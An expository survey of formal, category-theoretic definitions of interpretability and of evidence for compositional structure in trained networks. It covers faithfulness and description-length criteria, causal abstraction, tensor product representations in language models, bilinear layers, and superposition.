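The researchers who interpreted DreamCoder's library and NEAR's rule for sniffing supplied the meanings themselves. Readers add names such as "nth largest item" to a program, and a trained network's weights contain no names at all. Since 2023, several papers have used category theory to define what the reader adds, so that people can check whether an interpretation is complete and correct, and whether another would be better.

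### Wiring, computations and meanings

Tull and colleagues define a compositional model as a string diagram together with a functor F : S → C, which maps the category S of diagrams to the category C of computations. An interpretation adds a collection H of "human-friendly" terms and two maps into it. The abstract interpretation labels wires and boxes, for example by calling one wire "brightness". The concrete interpretation labels values and computations, such as 0 on the brightness wire as "dark" and 1 as "bright". A value's label must depend on its wire, because 0.5 is a medium brightness on one wire and a medium size on another. The two maps must agree wherever they cover the same wire or box. Either map may leave things out, but an interpretation is complete only if every wire and box has a label.

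Their running example predicts whether the ground outside a house is slippery. The season determines the sprinkler and the rain, those two determine the wetness, and the wetness determines the slipperiness. Here it is with invented numbers:

| Box | Label | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| f | sprinkler activation | on in summer, otherwise off |
| g | average rainfall | 1 mm in summer, 8 mm in autumn |
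| h | total moisture | rain, plus 5 mm if the sprinkler is on |
| k | inducing slipperiness | slippery at 5 mm or more |

Decision trees qualify as interpretable in the same way. One tree in the paper predicts bicycle rentals by first checking whether at most 400 days have passed since 2011. If so, it checks whether at most 100 days have passed; otherwise, it checks whether the temperature is at least 11 degrees. Each of the four paths ends in a predicted number of rentals. Every wire carries something familiar and every box is a readable test, so the diagram that defines the tree also serves as its explanation.

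Tull and colleagues also draw a transformer. Its input words have meanings, but the boxes that produce queries, keys and values are learned tables, and nobody has assigned meanings to the spaces they map into. Researchers have argued that particular attention heads sometimes track grammatical features, and each such finding would add a label. Tull and colleagues doubt that such labels will ever cover a whole network, because nothing in training makes a network use human concepts or keep each one in a single place.

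Any model can be drawn as a diagram. Pugh, Grundy and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Neural Networks via Coherent Functors*, even present any dense feed-forward architecture as a logical theory whose models are the networks of that architecture. Having a diagram therefore does not set the tree apart from the transformer, but having a complete interpretation does, because only the tree has one.

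The definition doesn't depend on size, so a decision tree with a million questions is as interpretable as one with three, although nobody could simulate the larger one in Lipton's sense. Tull and colleagues treat simplicity separately, since software could help a reader trace one route through a huge tree.

### Three kinds of explanation

A labeled diagram supports arguments that a list of inputs and outputs does not. The simplest shows that one variable has no influence on another. In the slipperiness model, no path leads from rain to the sprinkler, so rain can't affect the sprinkler whatever the boxes compute. Someone who wants to know why the sprinkler is on can ignore g. Fully connected networks rarely allow this kind of argument because every input has a path to every output.

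This conclusion describes the model and may not hold in the world. A real gardener, for example, might turn the sprinkler off when it rains. Tull and colleagues describe a bank whose model would have approved a loan if the applicant had earned £5,000 more and owned two pets. That may be true of the model, but buying pets doesn't make anyone more likely to repay.

In diagram surgery, we change part of the diagram and compare the results. In summer the sprinkler is on, the wetness is 6 mm and the ground is slippery. If we cut the wire from f and set the sprinkler to off, the wetness falls to 1 mm and the ground is no longer slippery. The same surgery in autumn changes nothing. Activation patching is also diagram surgery, but the wire it changes usually has no label.

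A rewrite explanation replaces parts of the diagram with equal parts until only the answer remains. For autumn, two equations are enough:

g(autumn) = 8 mm

k(h(s, 8 mm)) = slippery, whether s is on or off

The first equation turns k(h(f(autumn), g(autumn))) into k(h(f(autumn), 8 mm)), and the second turns that into "slippery". In words, autumn brings 8 mm of rain, which makes the ground slippery with or without the sprinkler, so the derivation doesn't depend on the value of f. One could trace every multiplication in a neural network this way, but Tull and colleagues wouldn't count that as an explanation, because the intermediate steps have no interpretation.

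In trained models the equations usually hold only approximately, and the errors can accumulate. In Duneau and colleagues' DisCoCirc model, for example, turning around twice changes almost nothing, but a proof that cancelled thirty turns in pairs would give the wrong answer. Tull and colleagues call rewriting their most speculative kind of explanation and say its practical use has yet to be demonstrated.

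### Checking labels against behaviour

In May 2026, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) built on these definitions in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, with the aim of measuring how good an interpretation is. They write I_S for the map from the wiring to human terms and I_C for the map from computations to human terms, and require

I_S = I_C ∘ F

The label a box gets from its place in the diagram must match the label someone would give it after studying what it computes. The `find[cat]` module that selected a ball breaks this rule, because its place in the program suggests "finds cats" but its behaviour suggests "finds balls".

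Both maps are necessary. I_S alone does not check the names against behaviour. If I_C is applied only to the behaviour of the whole model, two networks that reach the same answers through different computations get the same explanation. Read literally, though, the rule that boxes with the same behaviour share a label is too strict, because two boxes that both halve a number must share a label even if one dims a picture and the other shrinks it. Tull and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping track of the wires.

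A label can also be correct and useless. "A mathematical function" describes every box. Gauderis and colleagues therefore define compositional faithfulness, which requires that someone could rebuild each computation from its label. If I* is the rebuilding map and d measures the difference between two computations, then every box f must satisfy

d(F(f), I*(I_S(f))) ≤ ε

Suppose a learned box computes 0.556x − 17.8 and is labelled "converts Fahrenheit to Celsius". From the label, we can rebuild the formula 5(x − 32)/9. The two formulas differ by less than 0.08 degrees between 32 and 212 °F, so the label passes if the tolerance ε is 0.1. The label "a mathematical function" would be too vague for us to rebuild any formula from it.

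If every box passes with ε = 0, the rebuilt boxes compose into exactly the original model. With a positive tolerance, a later box can magnify the error. If the next box multiplies its input by 100, an error of 0.07 degrees becomes 7 degrees. The result also depends on which inputs d covers. Gauderis and colleagues suggest including values produced by interventions if the explanation is meant to support causal claims.

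### The cost of an explanation in bits

Several interpretations may be faithful enough, and Gauderis and colleagues prefer the shortest. They borrow the principle of minimum description length from statistics, which measures explanations by the number of bits needed to write them down. For a model M with diagram D, the length is

L(M, I_S) = L_rep(M) + L_int(M, I_C)

L_rep(M) = L(D) + Σ L(F(f))

L(D) is the cost of the wiring, and the sum adds the cost of the computation in each box. L_int is the cost of describing how to translate those computations into human terms. Gauderis and colleagues prove that the total is never smaller than the minimum length of the explanation itself:

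L(I_S(D)) ≤ L(M, I_S)

A computer can work out L_rep without asking anyone what the parts mean. A compressive refinement R redraws the boxes as diagrams of other boxes, giving a new model M′ with functor F′, so that

F = F′ ∘ R  and  L_rep(M′) ≤ L_rep(M)

The first condition keeps the behaviour the same, and in practice Gauderis and colleagues allow a small difference.

Their example is a linear classifier that takes 64 numbers and recognizes two animals and two colours. They charge 8 bits for each weight and 16 for each box or wire:

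| Diagram | Boxes and wires | Weights | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| one large table | 3 | 256 | 2,096 |
| a hidden stage that feeds both animal and colour | 10 | 208 | 1,824 |
| colour separated from the hidden stage | 9 | 200 | 1,744 |

The last step removes a wire and is exact only if that wire contributed nothing to the colour answer. A reader can then study animals and colours separately.

Since every box is linear, the two remaining boxes on the animal side can merge into a single table with 64 weights, which lowers the total further, to 1,136 bits. Merging removes the four hidden numbers between the two boxes, regardless of what they meant.

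Shorter is therefore not always clearer. Gauderis and colleagues handle this with a parsimony criterion. A refinement gives an explanation at least as concise as before if and only if

L_rep(M) − L_rep(M′) ≥ L_int(M′, I_C) − L_int(M, I_C)

The bits saved in describing the parts must at least cover any extra bits needed to interpret them.

Gauderis and colleagues also use refinement to compare existing methods. Some methods replace each part of a network with a clearer part that behaves similarly, so they miss any function spread across several parts. Others require only that the replacement match the network as a whole. They can find such functions, but findings about the replacement may not apply to any particular part of the original.

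### A short description with arbitrary parts

A linear map from 100 numbers to 100 numbers usually takes a table W of 10,000 weights. If the map has rank 2, its outputs depend on only two combinations of the inputs. It can then be written as

W = UV

where V is a 2-by-100 table that computes the two combinations and U is a 100-by-2 table that produces the outputs from them. Together they have 400 weights. At the prices above, the description shrinks from 80,048 bits to 3,280, and the refinement is exact.

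However, for any invertible 2-by-2 table A,

UV = (UA⁻¹)(AV)

Suppose the two middle numbers are an object's size and brightness. We can choose A so that they become size plus brightness and size minus brightness. The second table then recovers the size as half their sum and the brightness as half their difference. The new version computes the same map and also uses 400 weights and 3,280 bits, but people have no word for size plus brightness. L_rep is the same for both versions. Only 396 numbers are needed to specify the map, and the other four fix the choice of A.

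Gauderis and colleagues suggest choosing a code that gives shorter descriptions to models that look interpretable, for example by using fewer bits for a weight of zero. If size affects only the first 50 outputs and brightness only the other 50, then U has 100 zeros in the original version and none in the mixed version, so the version with size and brightness gets the shorter description. If both affect all the outputs, the original version has no zeros to shorten its description.

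They prove that every compressive refinement meets the parsimony criterion if the code ranks models by how easy they are to interpret, but that condition assumes most of what we wanted to know. They hope it holds because of a conjecture from earlier work, which they call the weak principle of explanatory optimism. According to this conjecture, people can understand most of the important behaviour of an intelligent system whose knowledge is explanatory. Their theorems don't require the conjecture, but where it fails, they expect the search for a simpler description to fail too.

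### Four symmetries

Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) published a competing definition in January 2026, in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*. They object that earlier accounts, including Tull and colleagues', offer no formal way to verify that a model is interpretable and no principles for designing one. Their definition is relative to a particular user and has four conditions:

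- Inference equivariance: the user can predict the model's outputs.
- Information invariance: the model reduces its input to a much smaller summary that keeps everything relevant to the answer.
- Concept-closure invariance: translating the model's concepts into the user's words keeps each word attached to the same objects. Translating "black" as "noir" passes, but translating it as "un" fails.
- Structural invariance: the model has a form that the user can reason about.

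Written as an equation, the first condition is

τ_Y ∘ P = P_h ∘ τ_X

where P is the model, P_h is the user's mental model, and τ_X and τ_Y translate inputs and outputs into the user's terms. The other three conditions make it practical. Checking it directly for black-and-white images of 10 by 10 pixels would take about 10³⁰ comparisons, one for each possible image. If the model first reduces each image to ten yes-or-no concepts, 1,024 are enough.

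Barbiero and colleagues illustrate the fourth condition with exclusive-or. Their model is based on x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂, the formula approximated by the parity program that Zhang and colleagues extracted. A student who thinks only in weighted sums can't reproduce this model, so it isn't interpretable for the student. It is interpretable for a researcher who can also use max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), because subtracting twice that quantity from x₁ + x₂ gives the same values for all four inputs.

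These conditions exclude many models. A decision tree that works on individual pixels fails because single pixels aren't concepts. A concept bottleneck fails if an unrestricted neural network makes the final prediction from the concepts. In the rank-2 example, the version with size and brightness could pass the third condition, but the mixed version would fail it for anyone without a concept of size plus brightness.

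Gauderis and colleagues reply that the symmetries are useful for designing new models but hard to apply to an existing network, which isn't guaranteed to have them. They also claim to recover each condition: equivariance from using functors, information invariance from lowering L_rep, concept closure from lowering L_int, and structural invariance from separating wiring from computation. This replaces a yes-or-no verdict with a scale. The last correspondence is weak, though, because separating wiring from computation doesn't take the user's abilities into account, so it wouldn't help the student with exclusive-or.

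The collection of human terms remains informal in all of these accounts. Tull and colleagues deliberately leave it to the user, because what counts as meaningful varies between users. Barbiero and colleagues describe the user mathematically, but assume that we already know which mental models the user can form. Gauderis and colleagues measure whatever they can without human terms and put the rest into L_int. Each account makes clear where human judgement enters, but finding out which concepts a person has would take experiments with people.

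An earlier paper, *Categorical Foundation of Explainable AI* (Barbiero, Fioravanti and colleagues, 2023), defines an explanation by its form. It describes a model that explains itself as a box

η : X × P → Y × E

which takes an input and parameters and returns a prediction and an explanation. An explanation is either a set of sentences in a formal language or something that gives those sentences a meaning. For example, "if it flies and is not an animal, it is a plane" is a syntactic explanation, and the table of cases in which that sentence is true is a semantic one. But nothing in the definition connects the explanation to how the box reached its prediction. A box that attached the sentence about planes to every answer would qualify. The definition works like a more detailed version of the `explanation` field in Symbolica's agent. It helps sort explanations into kinds, but a test such as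 compositional faithfulness has to establish whether they are true of the model.

### Causal abstraction

Another way to test an explanation is to propose an algorithm and check by intervention whether the network follows it. This is called causal abstraction. Take an algorithm that adds three numbers in two steps, S = a + b and then y = S + c. These two networks give the same answers as the algorithm:

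| | Hidden numbers | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | n₁ = 2(a + b), n₂ = c | n₁/2 + n₂ |
| Network 2 | n₁ = a, n₂ = b + c | n₁ + n₂ |

If we run the algorithm on (1, 2, 3) but replace S with 9, its value for (4, 5, 7), the output is 9 + 3 = 12. The corresponding change in Network 1 sets n₁ to 18, and the output is also 12. In Network 2, replacing n₁ gives an output of 9, and replacing n₂ gives 13. Only Network 1 therefore follows the algorithm, with n₁ representing twice S.

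Researchers have proposed many versions of this test. Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, show that several of them are instances of one equation. A query is a question one can put to a model, such as what it outputs if someone sets S to a given value. If Q_H is a query to the algorithm, Q_L is the corresponding query to the network, and the maps τ translate the network's values into the algorithm's, then

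Q_H ∘ τ_X = τ_Y ∘ Q_L

In the example, we can translate 18 into 9 and then query the algorithm, or query the network and then translate its output, and both give 12. When the two routes agree for every query, category theorists call the maps τ a natural transformation, which is a map between functors. Inference equivariance requires the same agreement, but only for ordinary inputs. A user who knows the algorithm can predict every output of Network 2, so Network 2 satisfies inference equivariance even though it doesn't follow the algorithm.

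Lorenz and Tull also define a stronger version, in which each step of the algorithm must match a particular piece of the network, not just give consistent answers to queries. In the strictest case, no translation is needed, and each step equals a diagram of network parts. Gauderis and colleagues say that their refinements fit this strict case. It is still an open question how often typical examples of causal abstraction meet the stronger condition.

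### Any algorithm fits any network

A concept may be spread over many neurons, so researchers let the translation combine them. The translation can then perform calculations that are wrongly attributed to the network. For example, a third network copies a, b and c into three hidden numbers and adds them all in its last step. We can describe its hidden state as (a + b, b, c), which is (3, 2, 3) for the run on (1, 2, 3). Setting the first entry to 9 gives (9, 2, 3), which translates back to a = 7, b = 2 and c = 3, and the output is 12. The network appears to have computed a + b as an intermediate step. If we describe the hidden state as (b + c, a, b), the same test suggests that the network computed b + c first, but the translation did the addition in both cases.

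Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove a general result of this kind in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. If the translation can be any reversible function, then any algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with any network that solves the task. The proof makes some further assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- Every layer keeps enough information to identify the input.
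- In every layer, some hidden state leads to each possible output.
- The network has room to match the order of the algorithm's steps.

Under these conditions, a sufficiently complicated translation can compute the input from the hidden state, compute what the algorithm would do, and output a hidden state that gives the same answer. This doesn't work for Network 2 because b and c can't be recovered separately from its hidden numbers.

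The experiments went further than the theorem because they included networks that could not solve the task. In one task, a language model is given a text in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, and the model has to supply "Juana". The proposed algorithm first works out the order in which the names appear. With a flexible translation, this algorithm aligned perfectly with randomly initialized, untrained models of every size Sutter and colleagues tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. On a simpler task of comparing inputs, alignment with an untrained network exceeded 80%.

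Linear translations tracked the largest language model's ability more closely and came near perfect alignment only when the model was fully trained. The dilemma in the title is that linear translations may miss information that some networks store in nonlinear ways, while more flexible translations may find information that the network doesn't contain.

One defence is to test the translation on unfamiliar material. The alignment was poor when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training, but test sentences with familiar names had not revealed the problem.

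Gauderis and colleagues respond by first looking for a short decomposition of the network and then reading candidate algorithms off it, rather than fitting a translation to an algorithm chosen in advance. This leaves less freedom, but the rank-2 map shows that some remains. Their formula also suggests a way to penalize flexible translations, since a translation that contains the whole algorithm takes many bits to describe, and those bits count towards L_int. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to weigh a translation's complexity against its accuracy. Bits would provide a common unit, but the result would depend on the chosen code, and Gauderis and colleagues do not calculate L_int even for their animal classifier. Sutter and colleagues advise deciding case by case, and using linear maps where there is reason to think the relevant features are linear.

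### Definitions with few experiments

Sutter and colleagues ran the only substantial experiments in this group of papers, and their results were a warning. The other papers consist almost entirely of definitions, theorems and small examples. Tull and colleagues explain toy models, Barbiero and colleagues wrote a position paper, and Gauderis and colleagues counted the bits of one small classifier by hand.

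Barbiero and colleagues defend starting with definitions by arguing that the lack of formal grounding has left the field with long lists of desirable properties and no agreement on how they relate. The definitions make some disagreements precise, such as whether a model counts as interpretable if a user can predict its behaviour but can't break it into parts. Gauderis and colleagues call their framework a blueprint for automating the search for explanations, and suggest carrying it out with tensor networks, which factor large tables much as UV factors W.

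Gauderis and colleagues' central claim is that a shorter faithful description is easier to understand. This could be tested directly by checking whether people given a shorter description predict the effects of an intervention better than people given a longer one, but the researchers have not run that experiment.

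## Do ordinary trained networks have compositional structure to be found?

Most networks in use have no named modules and no built-in grammar. The definitions of interpretation can still apply to them, but are useful only if training has produced parts that combine by some rule. In that case, algebra could describe networks that nobody designed to be modular, including large language models. Otherwise, a faithful description of a network might be no shorter than a list of its weights.

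### Storing order in a sum

Layers pass vectors (lists of numbers) to each other, so any structure has to fit into vectors. The simplest way to store two things in one vector is to add their vectors. But if A is (1, 0) and B is (0, 1), then "A B" and "B A" both become (1, 1), and the order is lost.

In the late 1980s the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed tensor product representations, which keep the order by giving each position a vector too. Smolensky calls the items fillers and the positions roles. Let the role "first" be (1, 0) and "second" be (0, 1). The tensor product f ⊗ r is a table that contains every entry of f multiplied by every entry of r. Adding one table for each item gives

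"A B" = A ⊗ first + B ⊗ second = [[1, 0], [0, 1]]

"B A" = B ⊗ first + A ⊗ second = [[0, 1], [1, 0]]

The rows stand for letters and the columns for positions. Multiplying the second table by the vector for "first" gives (0, 1), so the first item of "B A" is B. This step, called unbinding, recovers items without error if no role vector is a linear combination of the others.

The encoding T is a homomorphism. If S and S′ are collections of filler-role pairs with no pair in common, then

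T(S ∪ S′) = T(S) + T(S′)

Joining two lists takes one more step, because B moves from first position in "B" to second in "A B". Multiplying B's table on the right by [[0, 1], [0, 0]] moves its contents from the first column to the second. The size of the shift depends on the length of the first list, so the homomorphism maps each list to both its table and its length.

A trained network is unlikely to use such tidy vectors. Researchers therefore allow a further linear step, W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b, which can stretch and mix the numbers until no single one means anything. The structure still restricts how the vectors relate to each other. For example, if the roles are positions counted from the left, then

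T(Q M Z) − T(Q S) + T(V S) = T(V M Z)

because the contributions of Q and S cancel. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, use this kind of cancellation to explain why subtracting and adding a network's vectors can solve analogies.

### Replacing an encoder with an equation

In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) tested whether ordinary networks learn such representations. They started with a recurrent network trained to reverse lists of letters. Its encoder turns "Q M Z" into 64 numbers, and its decoder turns those numbers into "Z M Q".

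Their method, DISCOVER, begins with a guess about the fillers and roles. It then trains vectors for them, along with W and b, to bring the equation's output as close as possible to the encoder's. Finally, the researchers feed the equation's output to the original decoder. The score is the share of test lists for which the decoder's whole output is still correct.

The experiments compared five kinds of role. In the list "Q M Z C", M could be the second letter, the third from last, both at once, the letter between Q and Z, or simply a member of the list. For reversal, roles that combined the positions from both ends scored at least 99.98% in all ten copies of the network. Positions counted from the right did nearly as well, but positions counted from the left did poorly.

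McCoy and colleagues then trained four kinds of network, including transformers, to copy, reverse or interleave lists of up to six letters. With two-way positions, the equation averaged more than 99% in 11 of the 12 combinations of network and task, and 97.3% in the other. Two-way positions did better in every case than the scheme based on neighbouring letters, even though they have only 21 roles and that scheme has 729, so greater flexibility doesn't explain their success. For networks that sorted letters alphabetically, a task where input order is irrelevant, a scheme that recorded only which letters were present worked reasonably well.

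These failures matter because a sufficiently flexible translation can match any algorithm to any network, as Sutter and colleagues had shown. DISCOVER's formula is much more restricted, and it can fail if the guess about the roles is wrong.

### Sentences, sums and code in language models

McCoy and colleagues next examined seven language models, including Llama-3.1-8b and Gemma-3-27b. They trained a small decoder to reconstruct a sentence from the vector for its final full stop. An equation with two-way positions could replace that vector. An equation with grammatical roles worked substantially less well on complex sentences, which suggests that the vector mainly stores word order.

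The decoder often did better with the equation than with the vectors it had been trained on. In the middle layer of GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, its accuracy rose from 71% to 96%. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the model's vectors follow the symbolic structure only approximately and that the equation removes the noise. But the equation takes the correct words and positions as input, so it can restore information that is faint in the original vector. A high score therefore doesn't prove that the language model stores everything the equation does.

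Their most demanding test replaced vectors inside GPT-OSS while it worked on six tasks:

| Domain | Task |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic | calculate expressions such as 7 + −6 * 3 |
| Logic | choose the conclusion that follows from two premises |
| Code | predict the result of a short Python function |
| Language | make a sentence passive, put it in the present tense, or turn it into a question |

The researchers replaced the vectors in every layer for each part of the input that varied between problems. The best equations used roles specific to the task, such as "adjective modifying the object", and let each word's vector also store the words before it. GPT-OSS then did almost as well as with its own vectors. The largest average loss of accuracy was 2.36%, in arithmetic.

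### Editing one part of a representation

If the parts really combine by addition, an engineer should be able to remove one and add another. To change 3 to 8 in −2 + 3 * −4, McCoy and colleagues subtracted the equation's vectors for 3 in that role from GPT-OSS's own vectors and added those for 8. The model should then answer −34 instead of −14. Across 31 types of edit, the model gave the intended answer 90.3% of the time on average. Some edits changed the structure of the input:

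| Edit | Success |
|---|---|
| Change a number in an expression | 97.8% |
| Swap two numbers | 97.8% |
| Move a letter from one Python list to another | 95.0% |
| Move an adjective from the object to the subject | 98.0% |
| Move a prepositional phrase in the same way | 89.2% |
| Move a relative clause in the same way | 95.8% |

These edits are stronger evidence than the replacements, because they start from the model's own vectors and leave most of their content in place.

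The edits could still have worked by moving words to particular positions without regard to grammar. To check, the researchers took pairs of edits that moved an adjective between the same two positions, such as from fifth word to eighth, but changed the grammar differently, and applied each edit to the other's sentence. For sentences with prepositional phrases in the present-tense task, the matching edits always worked, while the swapped ones worked at most 7% of the time. The gap was smaller for some relative clauses, where swapped edits worked up to 61% of the time.

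Structure was also less localized than content. When the researchers edited only a word's own vectors, they could usually still replace it with another word, but they succeeded much less often in moving it to a different role. The vectors of later words evidently store some of that structure too, so an engineer who wants to change where an adjective belongs has to edit many vectors at once.

The researchers also tested whether networks combine fillers with roles or store every pair as a separate item. They withheld some pairs, such as C in third place, while fitting the equation. If the pairs were unrelated items, the equation could at best guess among 3! = 6 arrangements for a list with three unseen pairs. It did better than that for almost all the networks. The exceptions included GPT-OSS on arithmetic, so the evidence for reusable parts is weaker there.

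### What the equation leaves out

The equation describes how a network stores its input, but not how it works out an answer. In the arithmetic task, the equation adds a separate contribution for each symbol, so it can represent −6 and 3 but can't multiply them, which GPT-OSS still has to do. McCoy and colleagues also leave open how networks build these representations and how later parts of the network use them.

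The researchers had to supply the roles, which for GPT-OSS meant writing a parser for each task. A version of DISCOVER can find roles by itself, but this study did not use it. A good fit also doesn't identify the roles uniquely, because roles based on positions counted from both ends can reproduce those based on positions counted from the left. A simple program could solve every task in the study perfectly, whereas ordinary prose also depends on vague and irregular associations, which may not divide into fillers and roles.

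The equation can also fit a network's behaviour better than it fits the vectors themselves. Zhang and McCoy found that it explained more than 60% of the variation in the vectors for three language models reading sentences such as "the actor will see the chef". The unexplained variation may be noise or may hold information that matters in other tasks.

Even a network with compositional representations may fail on new combinations. McCoy and colleagues cite earlier work in which networks trained on sentences with "hedgehog" only as a subject often made errors when it was an object. They suggest that training may produce compositional representations only for combinations that occur in the data. If so, a clean structure found on familiar sentences might not hold for unfamiliar ones.

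### Layers that can be multiplied out

DISCOVER needs example inputs, and it approximates the vectors a network produces without explaining the weights. A different approach changes one operation in the architecture so that people can analyze the weights directly. The relu step makes this hard in an ordinary layer, because it follows a different formula on each side of zero. A bilinear layer has no such step. It applies two tables to the same input and multiplies the results entry by entry:

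g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx)

Suppose one output is x₁x₂. We can rewrite it as

x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)²

Any output of a bilinear layer can be written as a weighted sum of squares, and the formula holds for every input. The combinations of inputs inside the squares are called eigenvectors. A reader can rank the terms by weight and ignore the smallest.

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, first tried this on handwritten digits. For each digit, only a few of the 512 terms had much weight, and keeping just a handful kept accuracy within about 0.01% of the full model's. The two largest positive terms for the digit 5 responded to its horizontal top stroke at different positions, and the next two responded to its lower part.

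The researchers also found faults in the network by examining its weights. When the training images had no noise, some terms depended on pixels near the edge of the image, where digits rarely appear. Without running the network or training anything, the researchers used these terms to design patterns that made the network misread digits.

They then studied a six-layer language model with 33 million parameters, trained on simple stories. To find meaningful inputs and outputs for a layer, they used sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to split a model's vectors into many features, only a few of them active at a time. One output feature handled negation. When the input contained both a word such as "not" and a feature that favoured negative words, the output feature became active and favoured positive words such as "good".

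This is roughly the x₁x₂ example. The output had one large positive term and one large negative term. A sentiment feature alone activated both about equally, so they cancelled, but adding "not" strengthened the positive one. Together, the two terms had a correlation of 0.66 with the output feature's actual activity. Pearce and colleagues say they cherry-picked this circuit, but in models with up to 335 million parameters, two terms gave a correlation above 0.75 for most features when those features were active.

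Bilinear layers take slightly more data to train than SwiGLU, a layer common in current language models. On the same stories, the bilinear model's loss was 1.337 and the SwiGLU model's was 1.321. With equal training time, the losses were 1.337 and 1.336. Existing models can also be converted to bilinear layers. Pearce and colleagues gradually removed the extra nonlinearity from a model with 1.1 billion parameters, and its loss ended about 0.05 higher than with ordinary further training.

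Later reports differ on how well bilinear transformers perform. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (2026) describes them as comparable to standard transformers on language tasks. *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function* (2025) reports that they sometimes lag behind and proposes a replacement meant to close the gap while keeping the weights readable.

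Exact formulas can still be hard to interpret. The eigenvectors for an output must be at right angles to each other, but the concepts people use need not be. In deep models the method also uses the sparse autoencoder, so part of the analysis depends on example data.

### Structure that crosses layers

Analyzing one layer at a time can miss patterns that several layers produce together. *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces the χ-net, a stack of bilinear layers. Each layer multiplies two copies of its input, so three layers can express polynomials of degree up to 2³ = 8. Drawing every copy separately turns the network into a tree-shaped string diagram of linear maps, where every box in a given layer has the same weights. This diagram is a tensor network, which linear algebra can simplify as a whole.

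The researchers trained χ-nets to recognize digits in photographs of house numbers and compared them with relu networks:

| Hidden layers | χ-net | relu network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.8% | 85.7% |
| 2 | 84.2% | 86.4% |
| 3 | 85.4% | 87.3% |
| 4 | 86.5% | 88.0% |

Their algorithm changes the coordinates between layers without changing the function the network computes, ranks the new coordinates by their importance to the whole network, and removes the least important. In the three-layer network, it could remove about 70% of the coordinates without reducing accuracy. This is close to what Gauderis and colleagues later called a compressive refinement.

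The first two hidden layers did little multiplying and mostly added up patterns from the layer below, since about 90% of the weight in their interactions involved a constant. The researchers could therefore trace the last layer's main terms back to the pixels, where the terms looked like typical digits.

Treating each layer separately made the network look far more complicated than it was. At the four places measured, separate analysis gave between 83 and 229 effective dimensions, while analysis of the whole network gave between 2 and 13.

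It is unclear how far this extends. Dooms and colleagues expect deeper models to contain interactions that are harder to interpret. The survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) discusses only three substantive interpretability works of this kind. One of them, TensorLens, writes an entire transformer as a single linear operator, but the operator changes with the input, so each operator describes what the model did on one text rather than the whole learned function.

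### Do the weights fall into groups?

If useful parts span layers, they might appear as groups of neurons connected strongly within each group and weakly between groups. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) divided image classifiers into such groups and measured how much connection strength crossed the boundaries. It compared each network with 320 copies with weights shuffled within each layer.

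The results varied by dataset. Every network trained on pictures of clothing divided more cleanly than all its shuffled versions, as did two-thirds of those trained on handwritten digits. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, only one network in ten did, and five divided less cleanly than every shuffled version. Even the more modular networks were "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense". *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) found that large photograph classifiers reliably divided more cleanly than 99 of 100 shuffled versions, but this comparison is also relative.

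Other researchers looked for modules by function. *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2020) describes a method that freezes a trained network and searches for the weights needed for one subtask, such as addition in a network that can also multiply. The method then removes those weights to test whether the subtask depends only on them. But two tasks can share weights without one using the other's result, so shared weights don't establish composition.

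The search can also create the structure it appears to find. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2021) notes that choosing which weights to keep can produce a capable network even from random weights, so the study checked that its selections worked substantially better in trained networks than in random ones.

These measurements are at least five years old and are weak evidence about current language models. They do show that training can encourage grouping without producing modules with narrow interfaces. If many connections cross a group's boundary, an engineer can't replace the group without considering what all those connections carry.

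### More features than neurons

Even a group with few connections can have an unclear interface if each connection carries several signals. Superposition is the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have dimensions by letting the features overlap. For example, three features can share two numbers if their vectors point in directions 120 degrees apart:

(1, 0),  (−½, √3/2),  (−½, −√3/2)

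Reading a feature means multiplying the stored vector's entries by the matching entries of the feature's own vector, adding the products, and setting negative results to zero. If only the first feature is present, the readings are 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. If the first two are present, the readings are ½, ½ and 0, so the first reading depends on whether the second feature is present. The scheme works well when features rarely occur together, but it violates the requirement that a part mean the same thing whatever surrounds it.

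The list-reversing networks must do something similar, because they have only 64 numbers to store 546 possible pairs of 26 letters and 21 two-way positions. DISCOVER could describe these networks despite the overlap, probably because a list contains at most six pairs.

*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that a neuron that responds to several things isn't necessarily evidence of superposition. Suppose one neuron stores size plus brightness and another stores size minus brightness, as in the mixed version of the rank-2 map. Each neuron responds to both features, but a change of coordinates separates the features completely. No change of coordinates can do this for three features in two dimensions.

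Researchers now dispute how common superposition is. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that the field misread its best-known examples. Cammarata retrained an early image classifier with newer architectural features, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99–100% in the new version.

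Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neurons have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. These figures apparently count each neuron's positive and negative outputs separately. A neuron that seems to detect a mixture of things often detects one concept that has broadened. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and the audit is preliminary. The percentages also depend on what counts as one job and how strong a response must be to count.

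If the estimate holds up, researchers could often study neurons directly without first separating their signals. That would not imply that the vectors between layers are equally easy to interpret. McCoy and colleagues changed every number in a vector to edit one word or role, whereas Cammarata examined individual neurons. Both results could hold, because neurons with describable functions can still exchange information through vectors whose numbers mean nothing individually.
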